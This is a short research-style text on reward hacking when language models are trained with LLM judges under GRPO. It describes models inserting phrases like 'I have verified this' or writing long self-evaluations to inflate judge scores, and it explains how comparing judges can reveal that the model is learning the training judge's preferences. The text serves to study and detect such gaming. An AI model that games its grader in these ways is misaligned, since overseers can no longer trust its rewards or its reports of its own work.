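With GRPO, a bias in the reward affects training only if it favours some rollouts in a group over others. A bias that adds the same amount to every rollout has no effect, because it raises the group's average by that amount too. If a sound solution deserves 0.1 more than a flawed one, but the judge adds 0.2 for the words "I have verified this", a flawed solution with those words scores higher than a sound one without them.

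*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. Mang and colleagues argue that their model did not exploit a preference for longer solutions, because these were less likely to pass verification (correlation −0.24). But harder problems tend to have longer solutions and more errors, which could hide such a preference. Comparing the scores of long and short solutions to the same problem would be a better test.

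Kim and colleagues found that checking individual claims (VPS) worked better for a chess model than rewarding a judge's general impression of its reasoning. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge took about 25% more time, and the resulting model often wrote as if it were thinking aloud. GPT-4o rated that model's reasoning 2.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.4 after VPS.

Researchers can check during training whether a model is learning the preferences of the judge that grades it. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same responses with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. A widening gap between the two scores suggests that the model is learning the training judge's preferences, while a constant gap may mean only that one judge is more generous. The comparison can miss a bias that both judges share.
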